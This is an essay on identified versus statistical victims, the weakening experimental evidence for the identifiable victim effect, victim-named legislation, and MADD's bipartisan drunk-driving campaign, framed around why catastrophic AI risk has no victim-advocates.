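# Identifiable victims and statistical future harm in bipartisan issue movements

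## Identified, statistical and future victims

Bereaved parents and injured survivors have led some of the most successful safety campaigns in American politics. Their campaigns on drunk driving, opioids and children's online safety drew support from both Republicans and Democrats. A victim-advocate is someone who campaigns for a policy on the strength of their own injury or bereavement. A common explanation for their success is the identifiable victim effect, a claimed psychological tendency to give more help to a particular person in trouble than to unknown people in the same need. People who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence have no victim-advocate to bring before a committee, because the deaths they fear have not happened. Describing exactly what they lack takes some care, because writers use "identified" and "statistical" to mean several different things.

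### Schelling's two lives

The contrast goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. The post office, he wrote, would be "swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". He then imagined a report that without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and a few more patients will die. Hardly anyone, he thought, would cry or reach for a checkbook. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, credits the essay with introducing the terms "identified individual's life" and "statistical life".

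The example illustrates the effect well, but it is a poor experiment because the two cases differ in several ways at once. The girl is a child with brown hair, Christmas is coming, and she is certain to die without the money. The hospital patients have no stated ages, their extra risk is barely perceptible, and helping them requires a tax rather than a gift. Any of these differences could explain why people send the girl their nickels and dimes.

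Schelling himself wanted to help governments decide what safety is worth. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, explains the method with a city of one million people, where cleaner air cuts each resident's risk of early death by 1 in 500,000. The policy should save two lives, but each resident gets only a small reduction in risk, and people do put a price on small risks. Suppose each resident would pay ten dollars for that reduction. Ten dollars divided by 1/500,000 is five million dollars, which economists call the value of a statistical life. In Schelling's view, the valuation that should count is that of the people who might die.

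Statistical victims can have political influence, as two examples from Banzhaf's history show. In 1950 analysts at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, worked out the best bomber fleet for a first strike on the Soviet Union. They gave no weight to the lives of aircrews, and so recommended a large fleet of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Nobody could have said which airmen would die, but the commanders could imagine being among them. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a lower value on the statistical lives of elderly people than on those of younger ones. Public outcry, taken up in Congress, made the agency back down. Elderly people knew they belonged to the affected group, even though none of them knew which of them would die from air pollution.

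### Names, determination and occurrence

Three questions hide inside the word "identified". Does anyone know the victim's name? Is it settled who the victim is? Has the harm happened?

A victim can be identified without being named. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, counts an injured passenger in a wrecked car on a street corner as an identified victim whether or not passers-by know his name. His statistical victim is the person who, judging by traffic records, will be in a similar crash tomorrow.

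An experiment can vary whether the victim has already been selected while keeping everything else fixed. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) call victims "determined" once they have been selected, even if nobody learns anything about them, and report that people gave more to anonymous recipients who were determined. In their laboratory study, all the possible recipients had already lost their money, and the only thing undecided was which of them a given donor would help. "Undetermined" therefore involves much less uncertainty in that experiment than it does for a disaster that may never happen.

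In the reverse case, the victim is already known but the worst harm still lies ahead. Jessica McClure, a small child who fell into a Texas well in 1987, was alive and in danger while strangers sent her family $700,000. Rescue appeals follow this pattern, but a campaign for a safety law usually features a victim who can no longer be rescued and asks for help on behalf of other people.

Żuradzki distinguishes victims who can be identified afterwards from those for whom there may be no fact about who they are. After a mass vaccination, he suggests, it may not be true of any particular person that she would have died without it. Similarly, the parents of a child killed by a drunk driver can testify for a drunk-driving law before it passes, but if the law works, nobody can be identified afterwards as someone it saved.

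Five cases show how the answers combine.

| Case | Does anyone know the name? | Is it settled who the victim is? | Has the harm happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child whom a drunk driver killed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next year's road deaths | No | No | No, but past records support a forecast |
| A town with many overdoses | Neighbours do; outsiders often see a count | Yes for the dead, no for those who will die next | Yes, and it continues |
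| A teenager who died after using a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the chatbot's part in it may be in dispute |
| The dead of a possible AI catastrophe | No | No | No, and it may never happen |

The child and the teenager are both identified victims. A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash is usually easy to establish, but when a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, people may still argue about what the chatbot contributed to the death.

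The people who will die on the roads next year are statistical victims because a forecaster can predict roughly how many there will be, but not who. The town's dead are identified victims to the people who live there, who knew them as sons and classmates, while a legislator from another state may know them only as a rate per 100,000. Hearing about one of them is enough to change how the legislator sees them.

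Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Its victims are undetermined, meaning that their identities are not yet fixed because the harm has not happened and may never happen. They are less certain than next year's road deaths, which forecasters can estimate from decades of crashes. No comparable record of AI catastrophes exists, so people who accept the same facts about today's systems can disagree about whether there will be any victims at all. Who they would be depends on what went wrong, where and when. If a catastrophe happened several decades from now, many of them would be people not yet born. If it killed everyone, the victims would be everyone alive at the time, and the only uncertainty would be whether it happened. People who work to reduce the risk could therefore be saving their own lives, but the same is true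 of road safety, and Schelling's point was that people find it hard to feel much about deaths described in such general terms.

### Whether identified lives deserve priority

Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to give identified lives priority, and Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) collected the debate in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, whom Żuradzki quotes on AIDS spending in Africa, rejected priority and preferred prevention to treatment where it saves more people, since "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". Others answered that fairness gives people who are already sick a stronger claim even if fewer people survive overall, and Johann Frick included the fact that they are identified among the reasons. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, defends priority with the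 example of a collapsed mine. The money that would rescue one trapped miner could instead cut the risk of death for each of 100 others by about one percentage point, so either choice saves about one life in expectation. Stefánsson proposes that an increase in someone's chance of survival matters more, morally, when that chance is low. If the value of a chance is its square root, raising the trapped miner's chance from 0 to 1 is worth 1, and raising the chances of 100 others from 0.80 to 0.81 is worth about 0.56 in total. The same formula limits the priority, since raising the chances of ten million miners from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth over 500,000 times as much as saving the one man. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends priority from contractualism, the theory that an act is permissible only if we can justify it to each person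 it affects. Forced to choose between firing a revolver with one loaded chamber in six at a person and destroying a box with a one-in-six chance of holding someone, Zameska would destroy the box, because we certainly owe the person a justification, while the box may be empty. Żuradzki examines several defences of priority, including contractualist ones, and finds none convincing. Daniels first thought the preference for identified lives could have no moral force, then came to believe that reasonable people can disagree about it, which leaves open what a government should do.

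### What counts as bipartisan

Politicians use "bipartisan" generously, so the word needs measures that an outsider can check.

Votes by party are the firmest of these. A vote is bipartisan in a strict sense when most voting Republicans and most voting Democrats are on the same side. But a chamber can pass a bill by voice vote, which leaves no list of who supported it, and many bills never reach a vote. Sponsorship helps in those cases, since members of Congress and state legislators put their names to bills early on. The balance of sponsors matters, because a bill with thirty Democratic sponsors and one Republican is bipartisan only in name. Sponsoring a bill also takes less commitment than voting for it, since a member can sponsor a bill, take the credit and do nothing when it dies in committee.

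The usual measure of bipartisan agreement among the public is the opinion gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer. It should be read alongside the level of support, since two equally indifferent parties also have a gap of zero. The gap also depends heavily on the question. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI, a gap of 20 points. But in a 2025 Pew survey reported by Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were more excited than concerned about AI, and 39% of each party were equally excited and concerned. In the surveys for Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), which covered 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, large majorities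 of both parties favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

Partisan gaps also change over time, so a cause can look bipartisan simply because someone measured it early. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher two years later.

Gaps change partly because of issue ownership, the public's association of an issue with one party. Stubager and Slothuus (2013) quote the political scientist John Petrocik's 1996 definition, in which voters see one party as "better able to 'handle'" a problem than its opponents. Parties then have a reason to talk about the issues they own and to be wary of those the other side owns. In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan recounts that Americans consistently told pollsters between 1981 and 2012 that Republicans would handle taxes better. Ownership of the issue also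 came to constrain Republicans themselves. Conservatives blamed President George H. W. Bush's defeat in 1992 on his having accepted a tax increase, and over the next twenty years not one Republican in Congress voted for another broad-based one.

A party's ownership of an issue can weaken. A July 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found the Republican advantage on immigration narrowing. Neither party clearly owned AI by the spring of 2026. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters around the start of March, and The Washington Times (2026) summarized the result as distrust of both parties. According to figures reprinted in The Greek Courier (2026), 20% thought Republicans were better on AI, 19% said Democrats, 33% said neither was good and 24% saw no difference. An April poll by Fox News (2026) had Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. An issue that neither party owns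 is open to a bipartisan campaign, but also to being claimed by either party.

### The claim to be tested

The argument for victim-advocates in AI policy is that they kept causes such as drunk driving, opioids and children's online safety bipartisan, and that catastrophic AI risk has no such advocates, which makes it harder to win both parties' support for laws against it.

The historical claim that identifiable victims helped make movements bipartisan is causal, so it isn't enough to show that a grieving mother testified at a hearing and a lopsided vote followed. The issue might have had bipartisan support anyway, because neither party was closely associated with it, because the dead came from both parties' districts, or because no powerful group stood to lose much. Issues that became partisan despite having prominent victim-advocates, such as gun control, are evidence against any simple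 version of the claim.

Strictly speaking, an AI catastrophe has no identified victims yet, because none has occurred. Having victims to point to would not necessarily bring the two parties together. One possible substitute is the borrowed victim, a person whom an AI system has already hurt and whose case campaigners use to argue for rules on catastrophic risk. The parents of a teenager who died after using a chatbot can speak with authority about that death. But their listeners may want safer chatbots for children without considering mass death or loss of control, and a law written to satisfy them may not regulate the most dangerous systems.

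## Whether a victim's story changes minds: the experiments

If victim-advocates owe their success to the identifiable victim effect, the effect should appear in experiments that show some people an identified victim and others a statistic. Psychologists have run dozens of these experiments since the 1990s, most of them about small gifts to charity. The early ones found large effects that later researchers have struggled to replicate. A few newer experiments measure support for proposed laws, which is closer to what victim-advocates want, and in these a victim's story does seem to increase support.

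### The early donation experiments

In 1997 Jenni and Loewenstein compared four possible explanations of the effect, which Small and Loewenstein later summarized. The first was vividness, because people see identified victims' pictures and hear about their families. The second was certainty. An identified victim's fate is certain, and because people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, letting a doomed child die may feel worse than failing to prevent an unknown death. The third was hindsight, because people can ask who was to blame once a harm has happened. The fourth was proportion. A disease that kills 100 people is much more disturbing if they are everyone in a group of 100 than if they are spread across a whole country. A girl trapped in a well is the only person at risk, so rescuing her saves the whole group.

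Jenni and Loewenstein found strong support for only one explanation, that people care more when the victims are a larger proportion of the group at risk. If that is the whole explanation, naming a victim doesn't matter in itself, and a small town where many families had lost someone might move people almost as much as a single child.

Small and Loewenstein's 2003 experiments varied only whether the recipient had already been chosen. Students at Carnegie Mellon University each started with $10 in paper tokens, and half of them then drew a card that took the money away. Each student who had kept the $10 could share it with one who had lost it, knowing that person only as a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who already had a number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who would draw one later. About the same share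 of each group gave something, so the timing of the draw affected how much people gave more than whether they gave. The researchers assigned the 76 students to one version or the other in groups of ten, so a single generous group could have shifted the averages.

The second experiment took place in public places around Pittsburgh, including the airport and shopping centres. 234 people earned $5 for filling in a survey and then read an appeal from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. Everyone read about the same four families. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and in the other it would choose later. Participants were not told which family in either version. Gifts averaged $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

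Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, also varied the number of victims. Israeli students read about either one sick child or a group of eight who needed an expensive treatment to survive, with or without names, ages and photographs. Students said they would give more for the single identified child than for any of the alternatives, and that child also caused them more distress. Identifying the children in the group of eight had no comparable effect. Taken at face value, this suggests that a campaign should feature one family rather than several.

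In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then handed them an appeal from Save the Children about hunger in southern Africa and Ethiopia. One version gave statistics about the food crisis, and the other had a photograph and a short description of a little girl. People who saw the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for people who saw the statistics.

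Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people respond more strongly to specific people in trouble than to statistics. The lesson cut gifts to the girl to $1.36 and left gifts to the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.26, so it made people more consistent only by making them less generous. The evidence on feelings was weaker than the evidence on donations. People who saw the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who saw the statistics, although feelings and gifts were more closely correlated among those who saw her without the lesson.

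In a further experiment, the researchers showed some donors both the child's story and the statistics. According to *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on how charts affect emotions, those donors gave little more than people who saw only the statistics. This suggests that a campaigner who shows a photograph and then a chart could do little better than one who shows only the chart.

### The effect shrinks

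In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley combined the results of 41 comparisons from 13 articles. The average correlation between seeing an identified victim and helping was r = .05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Identification therefore accounted for a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping (r² = .0025).

If donors who saw an identified victim are paired at random with donors who did not, and donations follow a bell curve, an effect of r = .05 means that the donor who saw the victim will have given more in about 53 of every 100 pairs. With no effect, the figure would be 50. Donations in the experiment by Small and colleagues had a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of about $2, so an effect of r = .05 would raise the average donation there by about 20 cents. The gap they measured was $1.66.

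| Estimate | r | Variation accounted for | Pairs in 100 where the identified-victim donor gives more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Feeley, all comparisons | .05 | 0.25% | 53 |
| Lee and Feeley, one identified victim | .10 | 1% | 56 |
| Lee and Feeley, a group of identified victims | −.09 | 0.8% | 45 |
| The same studies after correction for publication bias | .002 | under 0.001% | 50 |

Lee and Feeley looked for conditions that made the effect stronger, and only the number of identified victims made a clearly significant difference. The effect was detectable in studies that used photographs, children, poverty, victims who were not to blame, and real money, but not in studies without those features. These differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the effect may be weaker for a father testifying about a car crash than for a charity poster, because his testimony has only some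 of those features.

The last row of the table comes from Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. They suspected publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and of researchers to leave the others unpublished. This bias distorts results more when studies have few participants. Small and colleagues had about 30 people in each of their four groups, and a comparison between two groups of that size reaches statistical significance only if the gap is about half a standard deviation, or roughly a dollar in their case. If the true effect were 20 cents, such a comparison would usually not be significant, and the rare significant result would be at least five times the true effect. An 80% chance of detecting a 20-cent effect would require about 1,570 people in each group.

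Lee and Feeley had checked for publication bias and found little cause for concern. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies with a newer method that averages the results of many statistical models, some of which allow for missing studies. They found moderate evidence of publication bias, and the average effect after correction was r = .002. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

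They also repeated the Save the Children experiment, with hypothetical donations, and found no difference in giving between people shown the girl and people shown the statistics. Within their margin of error, identifying the victim explained at most 0.3% of the variation in giving, compared with 6% in the original experiment. The replication therefore rules out an effect close to the original one, but not the 0.25% that Lee and Feeley estimated.

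Majumder and colleagues repeated the second of Kogut and Ritov's studies with American participants recruited online, and analysed the answers of 1,835 people. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither the number of children nor their identification made a difference, and a single identified child did not attract larger donations. Some of the identified children were American and others were Russian. Participants offered the Russian children about a quarter of a standard deviation less than the American ones, and also less than unidentified children. Naming a victim can therefore reduce sympathy if the name marks the victim as an outsider.

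### Objections to the replications

One defense of the effect, made in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, is that the original work on statistics and sympathy used actual donations, and people may behave differently when the money is imaginary. Imaginary money is easy to give away, and in Majumder's study the average offer was about $3 of the $5. In one version more than a third of participants offered all of it, which left little room for a better appeal to raise the total. But the study that Majumder repeated had also asked about hypothetical gifts, so imaginary money alone cannot explain why the result changed. Lee and Feeley's figures give the defense some support, since the studies with real money averaged r = .08, though that is still a small effect and comes from the uncorrected literature.

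Another reply is that the replications identified their victims too weakly. Majumder and colleagues showed slightly blurred photographs on a screen, which is a good reason not to apply their result to meeting a bereaved mother. But this reply is a poor defence of the original claim, because the early researchers reported that very little identification was enough. Small and Loewenstein got their effect with a number on a slip of paper. Later researchers have mostly not scrutinised that finding, since Lee and Feeley left it out of their meta-analysis on the ground that its recipients were not victims. The claim that people give more once a recipient has been chosen, even if they know nothing else about the recipient, rests mainly on two modest experiments.

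*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, from Replication Index, raises a more technical objection to the averaging method behind the corrected figure of r = .002, though it does not discuss victims. By default, the method starts from a 50% probability that the average effect is exactly zero, and it favours small effects among the other possibilities. When the data are weak, a true effect of .20 could shrink to .10 at one step and to .05 at the next. The article adds that an average of zero can hide real effects in opposite directions, which could matter here because Lee and Feeley found a positive effect for single victims and a negative one for groups. But the case against a large effect does not depend on the averaging method. The three largest studies in the meta-analysis all found effects close to zero, including one with 12,802 participants that found a correlation of .004.

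Few replications exist. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public register of repeated experiments, lists one replication of *Sympathy and callousness* and one of the study by Kogut and Ritov. Both failed, and neither used real money. A large replication with real donations could still find a modest effect. For now, the best estimate is that adding a name and a face to a charity appeal does very little on average, and this effect is not a sound explanation for why a law passed.

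### Stories attached to bills

American legislators often name bills after victims, and several researchers have tested whether this wins support. In *The power of victim narrative*, Reed, Hanzelin and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which people read a proposed law and voted on it. Some versions of the law came with a victim's name and story, and others did not. Petrova (2026) reports the details in *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims*.

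In the first experiment, 112 students read a real bill to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention. Half of them also read about Rosemary, a teenager with a history of depression who died by suicide after six weeks in solitary confinement. Everyone who read about her voted for the bill, compared with about three quarters of the others. This was partly because some students who saw only the legal text thought the bill promoted solitary confinement and voted against it. Nobody who read Rosemary's story made that mistake.

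In the second experiment, 194 adults recruited online considered a bill requiring people on parole to wear devices that monitor alcohol and drug use. Some also read a story about a teenager who died in a collision caused by an intoxicated driver. Nearly 80% of those who read the story approved the bill, compared with about 60% of those who did not. Expressed as a correlation, the measure used for the donation studies, that gap is about .2, or about four times Lee and Feeley's average. But the sample was small, and if the two groups were about equal in size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 33 percentage points.

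The third experiment tested the name and the story separately. Some of the 365 students saw only a bill named after a victim, some read only the victim's story, and others got both or neither. The story raised approval substantially. The name alone made little difference, and on the main measures that difference could have been due to chance.

Krystia Reed, who led the research, has warned about what she calls "lawmaking by anecdote". In *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), a statement from her university, the University of Texas at El Paso, she says that sympathy often drives approval and that "voters and lawmakers may prioritize emotion over evidence". A related phrase, "crime control theater", describes laws that calm the public after a horrible crime but don't prevent the next one. The statement's example is sex offender registries, which critics blame for homelessness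 and repeat offending. The best-known law of this kind is Megan's Law, named after a murdered seven-year-old. A 2005 review by Welchans, summarized in Fanarraga's *What's in a Name?* (2020), found public support for the law but no evidence that it reduced repeat sexual assaults.

The warning is reasonable, but the experiments support only part of it. They show that a story can raise support for a bill whose text stays the same, but not that the extra support was irrational. A voter who had never thought about solitary confinement learned from Rosemary's story that it can go on for weeks and that a child had died after it, and those facts are relevant to the vote. Reed and colleagues also didn't give anyone a factual explanation of the same length with no victim in it, which would have separated the effect of sympathy from the effect of understanding the bill. Sympathy appeared to explain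 why the story worked in the second experiment, but in the third the story increased both sympathy and support, and the sympathy did not account for the support. None of the experiments compared good bills with bad ones, so they did not test whether stories help bad bills more.

Socia (2022), in *Driving Public Support*, tested whether it matters who the victim is. In August 2020, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about a proposed law against distracted driving. One group read that the bill responded to recent accidents. The others read that it responded to the death of a particular pedestrian, struck by a driver checking email on a phone, and the bill carried the victim's first name. The victim was a child or an adult called Latisha, Trisha, DeShawn or Shawn Davis, names chosen to suggest a Black female, white female, Black male and white male victim, respectively.

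Across all eight victims, the odds of strong support were 1.61 times as high as for the unnamed bill. About half of the whole sample strongly supported the law, so this implies roughly 39% strong support without a victim and 51% with one. Of the eight, only the Black woman, the Black girl and the Black boy raised strong support significantly above the level for the unnamed bill. Strong support was lowest with the white woman, 23 percentage points below the level with the Black woman. These results were contrary to Socia's expectation that a white girl would be the most effective victim, which was in line with a theory in criminology that the public has an "ideal victim" in mind. Whether the victim was a child or an adult made no significant difference.

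Socia suggests that the timing may explain this, since there were nationwide protests over the killing of Black Americans. If so, the effect of a particular victim depends on the news, and a result from August 2020 is a poor guide to other times. The result also calls for caution because only about 110 people read each version, and because Socia reduced a seven-point scale to "strongly support" versus everything else after seeing that this answer showed a different pattern from the rest. The name and the story always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

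Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan (2022), in *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?*, showed 524 American adults a conservative, liberal or nonpartisan law and varied only its title, which was an acronym, a victim's name, the sponsor's name or a plain description. Right-leaning readers rated the conservative law about 9 out of 10 when its title was an acronym and about 6 when it was named after a victim. The title did not affect left-leaning readers' ratings of that law or anyone's ratings of the other laws.

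A gap of three points on a ten-point scale is very large for a change of title. But the comparison is between an acronym and a victim's name, so a stirring acronym may have raised one score without the name having lowered the other. The researchers divided participants by politics and among several titles, which leaves few right-leaning readers for any one comparison. They also acknowledge that their online sample may not represent the country and that people saw each title only once. Still, a victim's name did not reliably help, which fits the finding by Reed and colleagues that a name without a story adds little.

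None of these experiments shows that victims bring the parties together. The bills that Reed and colleagues used already had majority support, and none was strongly partisan. A story that raised approval by 20 points among both Republicans and Democrats would make a bill more popular without narrowing the gap between them. In the second experiment, the story still increased support after the researchers controlled for people's views on bodily autonomy and on how harsh the law already was, so it did not only persuade people who were inclined to agree. Overcoming party loyalty is harder, and gun policy is the obvious issue on which to test it. Socia suggests that naming a mask rule after someone who had died of COVID-19 might have won it some support during the pandemic, but perhaps not enough to overcome the partisan fight.

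### Why bills and donations give different answers

The two sets of results look inconsistent only if both measure the same thing, and they mostly don't.

The donation studies compare different ways of presenting victims. All participants learn that children are starving or sick, and the studies test whether one identified child receives more than the rest. In the experiments by Reed and colleagues, one group read a story that told them the problem existed, what it did to people and how the bill was supposed to help. The comparison group read a page of legal text that mentioned no victims. A paragraph of statistics might have had some of the same effect as the story, so strictly speaking these experiments do not test the identifiable victim effect. Socia came closer to testing it, because the people who read about the unnamed bill did hear about "recent high-profile accidents". The gap there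 was smaller, at about 12 points.

The victims also play different roles. In the donation studies, they are usually the people who will get the money, or they represent those people. A law named after a dead teenager protects other people, and if the story persuades voters, it does so by making a danger to strangers seem real. This is the result that matters for safety campaigns, since it suggests that one person's death can win support for protecting people nobody can yet identify. But each death was an example of the harm the bill addressed, so the experiments did not test whether a story about one danger builds support for rules about a different one.

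In several of the early donation studies, giving meant parting with real money, while a vote on a hypothetical bill costs nothing. Sympathy too weak to prompt a donation may still be enough to make an indifferent person support a bill. That support could disappear once voters hear about the law's cost or hear from its opponents, and none of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

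The results may also be partly due to chance. Apart from Socia's survey, the bill experiments are about as small as the donation experiments that later failed to replicate, and journals have the same preference for positive results. The 20-point gap may shrink in a repeat of the study with several thousand people. The finding that stories have some effect seems more likely to hold up than any particular estimate of its size, because three experiments with two different bills and different kinds of participants had results in the same direction. The students' misreading of the bill on solitary confinement also suggests a simple reason for the effect.

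### Legislators and the cost of a no vote

None of these experiments tested legislators. In Roll Call's *Putting a Face on a Bill* (2011), the Kansas Republican Lynn Jenkins described how she came to sponsor the Kelsey Smith Act, named after a murdered teenager. Investigators found Smith's body through her phone's location records, which the phone company had refused to release without a subpoena. The bill would make companies hand over such records sooner in an emergency. Jenkins said that she would not have known about the problem without hearing Smith's story, and that tragic stories can help bring people together behind a bill. In this case the story had its main effect before any vote, by bringing the problem to the attention of someone who could introduce a bill. An experiment that starts by giving people a finished bill cannot measure that effect.

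Legislators also worry about how a vote will look. Former congressman John Duncan Jr., whom Sheppard and colleagues quote, said that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, "nobody wants to vote against anything with the word 'security' in it". A victim's name can have the same effect. Socia cites earlier writers who argue that it lets a bill's supporters present opponents as being against the victim. In the 1990s, a legislator who questioned Megan's Law risked appearing indifferent to a murdered child and her family. Participants in an online survey take no such risk, so the experiments could understate a victim's effect on legislators. Sheppard and colleagues report that in 2019 South Carolina's state senators barred themselves from naming bills after people or animals, to keep emotion out of their decisions.

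Private opinion can still matter to legislators indirectly. Sheppard and colleagues cite an experiment in which state legislators who received data on their constituents' opinions became more likely to vote in line with those opinions. If a story changes public opinion, it may therefore change some legislators' votes too.

The history of actual laws is suggestive but hard to interpret. Fanarraga collected all 47 federal laws named after victims between 1990 and 2019, which honour 63 people. More than half had failed as similar bills without a victim's name before passing with one. Fanarraga concludes that lawmakers mostly use victims to pass what they already wanted. According to a story that Sheppard and colleagues repeat as legend, the 1990 AIDS funding law passed after its sponsors added the name of Ryan White, a boy who had caught HIV from a blood transfusion. Even people hostile to gay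 men and drug users could not blame him for his illness.

This record cannot show that the names helped the bills pass. Only about one bill in twenty becomes law, so successful laws often follow failed versions, whatever their titles. A bill's wording, its sponsors and the majority in Congress may also change between attempts. Fanarraga counted only laws that passed, and nobody can calculate whether a name improves a bill's chances without also counting the victim-named bills that failed.

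Fanarraga found that in about 71% of cases, the victims or their relatives had also worked to get legislation passed. Participants in an experiment read a few paragraphs once, while a determined parent may meet legislators, talk to reporters and come back the following year. The effect of a name on real bills is therefore hard to separate from the effect of years of lobbying. Neither a family's campaign nor a victim's name guarantees that a bill will pass. Since 2017 Oklahoma legislators have repeatedly proposed a ban on using phones while driving in school zones, named after Bobbi White, a teacher who died in a distracted-driving crash. When Socia wrote about it in 2022, it had still not passed the state Senate.

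## How bereaved parents became messengers neither party attacked: drunk driving

In May 1980 a drunk driver hit and killed thirteen-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked to a church carnival in Fair Oaks, California, then drove away. By September her mother, Candace Lightner, who sold real estate, had incorporated Mothers Against Drunk Drivers (MADD), which became Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1984. Within a few years politicians of both parties were passing the laws MADD wanted.

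Federal officials had been showing legislators drunk-driving death figures since the 1960s, according to the Office for Victims of Crime's *Drunk Driving*, a training chapter from the US Justice Department. A record 50,145 people died on American roads in 1978, and the New York Times gave the news two column inches. California's alcohol coordinator for traffic safety recalls watching one drunk-driving bill after another fail in the state, in *MADD* (2009), a reprint of the organisation's own history.

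One reason for the failures is that many legislators and jurors sympathised with the driver. *Collective Action and News Report Framing* (Low, 2004) cites the argument that legislators avoided tougher laws because they and their constituents might be the ones arrested. Jurors could have the same thought. As a television news photographer, Low had covered the 1994 trial in Nashville of a drunk driver who killed three people. One of the jurors who favoured a lesser charge admitted to driving drunk the previous weekend.

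### From the courts to the task forces

The man who killed Cari had several drunk-driving arrests and had left jail two days earlier, after another hit-and-run. In *Drunk Driving's Biggest Foe*, Lerner (2016) recounts that a police officer told Lightner the man would surely not go to prison, explaining, "That's the way the system works." When Lightner asked the motor vehicle department for the man's driving record, staff refused and told her to talk to judges, whose offices referred her to state agencies. The judge in the case treated the driver's alcoholism as a mitigating factor and gave him less than the maximum sentence. According to vLex's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving*, the driver served his two-year sentence in a work camp and a halfway house.

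MADD campaigned for legal changes in response to each of these rebuffs: easier access to drivers' records, less discretion for judges, an end to plea bargaining and a right for victims to describe in court what the crash had done to them. Lightner could plausibly argue that stricter treatment of repeat offenders would have kept this driver off the road, so her story also supported the bill.

She and a friend placed classified advertisements to find other victims. In Maryland, a driver with 37 traffic violations had hit Cindi Lamb's car at 120 miles an hour in November 1979, leaving her five-month-old daughter Laura paralysed. The two mothers began working together, and MADD dates its first national press conference, in Washington, to 2 October 1980. At press conferences, mothers appeared with their injured children or held up photographs of children who had died. Michael Barnes, a Democratic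 congressman from Maryland, introduced a bill against drunk driving, and Laura's story spread across the country with it.

In California, Lightner asked the governor, Jerry Brown, also a Democrat, for a state task force on drunk driving. It was a shrewd first request because it cost almost nothing, was unlikely to meet objections, and would oblige officials to study the problem and recommend something. Brown eventually agreed and made Lightner its first member. In 1981 the state passed a law with minimum fines and mandatory imprisonment. Lightner told Voice of America that the strategy was to ask for task forces at every level, from city councils to the White House. President Ronald Reagan, a Republican, set up a national commission in 1982 and appointed her to it. According to *Youth and road toll*, more than 42 states eventually formed task forces, largely because of pressure from MADD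 and similar groups. Dozens of state laws followed, as did a 1984 federal law that pushed states to raise the drinking age to 21.

### Who ran the chapters

MADD had about 100 local chapters in 1982. By the end of 1984 it had 325, in 47 states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lightner, Candy*. This spread mattered because a legislator in Ohio or Alabama could more easily ignore a Californian than a bereaved parent who voted in the district.

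*Grass-Roots Activism and the Drunk Driving Issue* (Weed, 1987) reports a telephone survey of chapter officers from 1984 and 1985. Most were married, moderately educated women who were also active in other community organisations. Many were crash victims or had lost a family member in a crash. They believed that other local groups supported them, and they favoured public awareness and stiffer penalties, which Weed connects to a traditional belief in individual responsibility. Such people already ran parent-teacher associations and church committees, and a politician of either party would have struggled to portray them as radicals.

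Researchers later surveyed 1,785 MADD members for a study funded by the National Institute of Mental Health, and 1,448 of them (81%) were bereaved or injured. That is not a reliable estimate for the whole membership, because the study was about how victims fared and the researchers may have sought them out. *Legacy of Leadership* (2005), a feature in MADD's magazine *Driven*, gives the histories of all eight national presidents between 1980 and 2002. Six had lost a child to a drunk driver. A seventh had been injured in a crash along with her husband, and the eighth had a nine-year-old son who survived with severe head injuries. MADD could therefore replace its spokesperson without losing the authority that came from being a victim.

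Chapter volunteers also explained court procedure to families and sat with them through trials. Others watched how judges and prosecutors handled drunk-driving cases and reported the results to the press. They found that courts often failed to impose the full licence suspension the law provided, according to *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*. Volunteers had to count cases to see this pattern, because no single victim's story could have revealed it. Activists then pushed for laws letting motor vehicle departments suspend a licence at arrest, before any trial, and 40 states adopted them.

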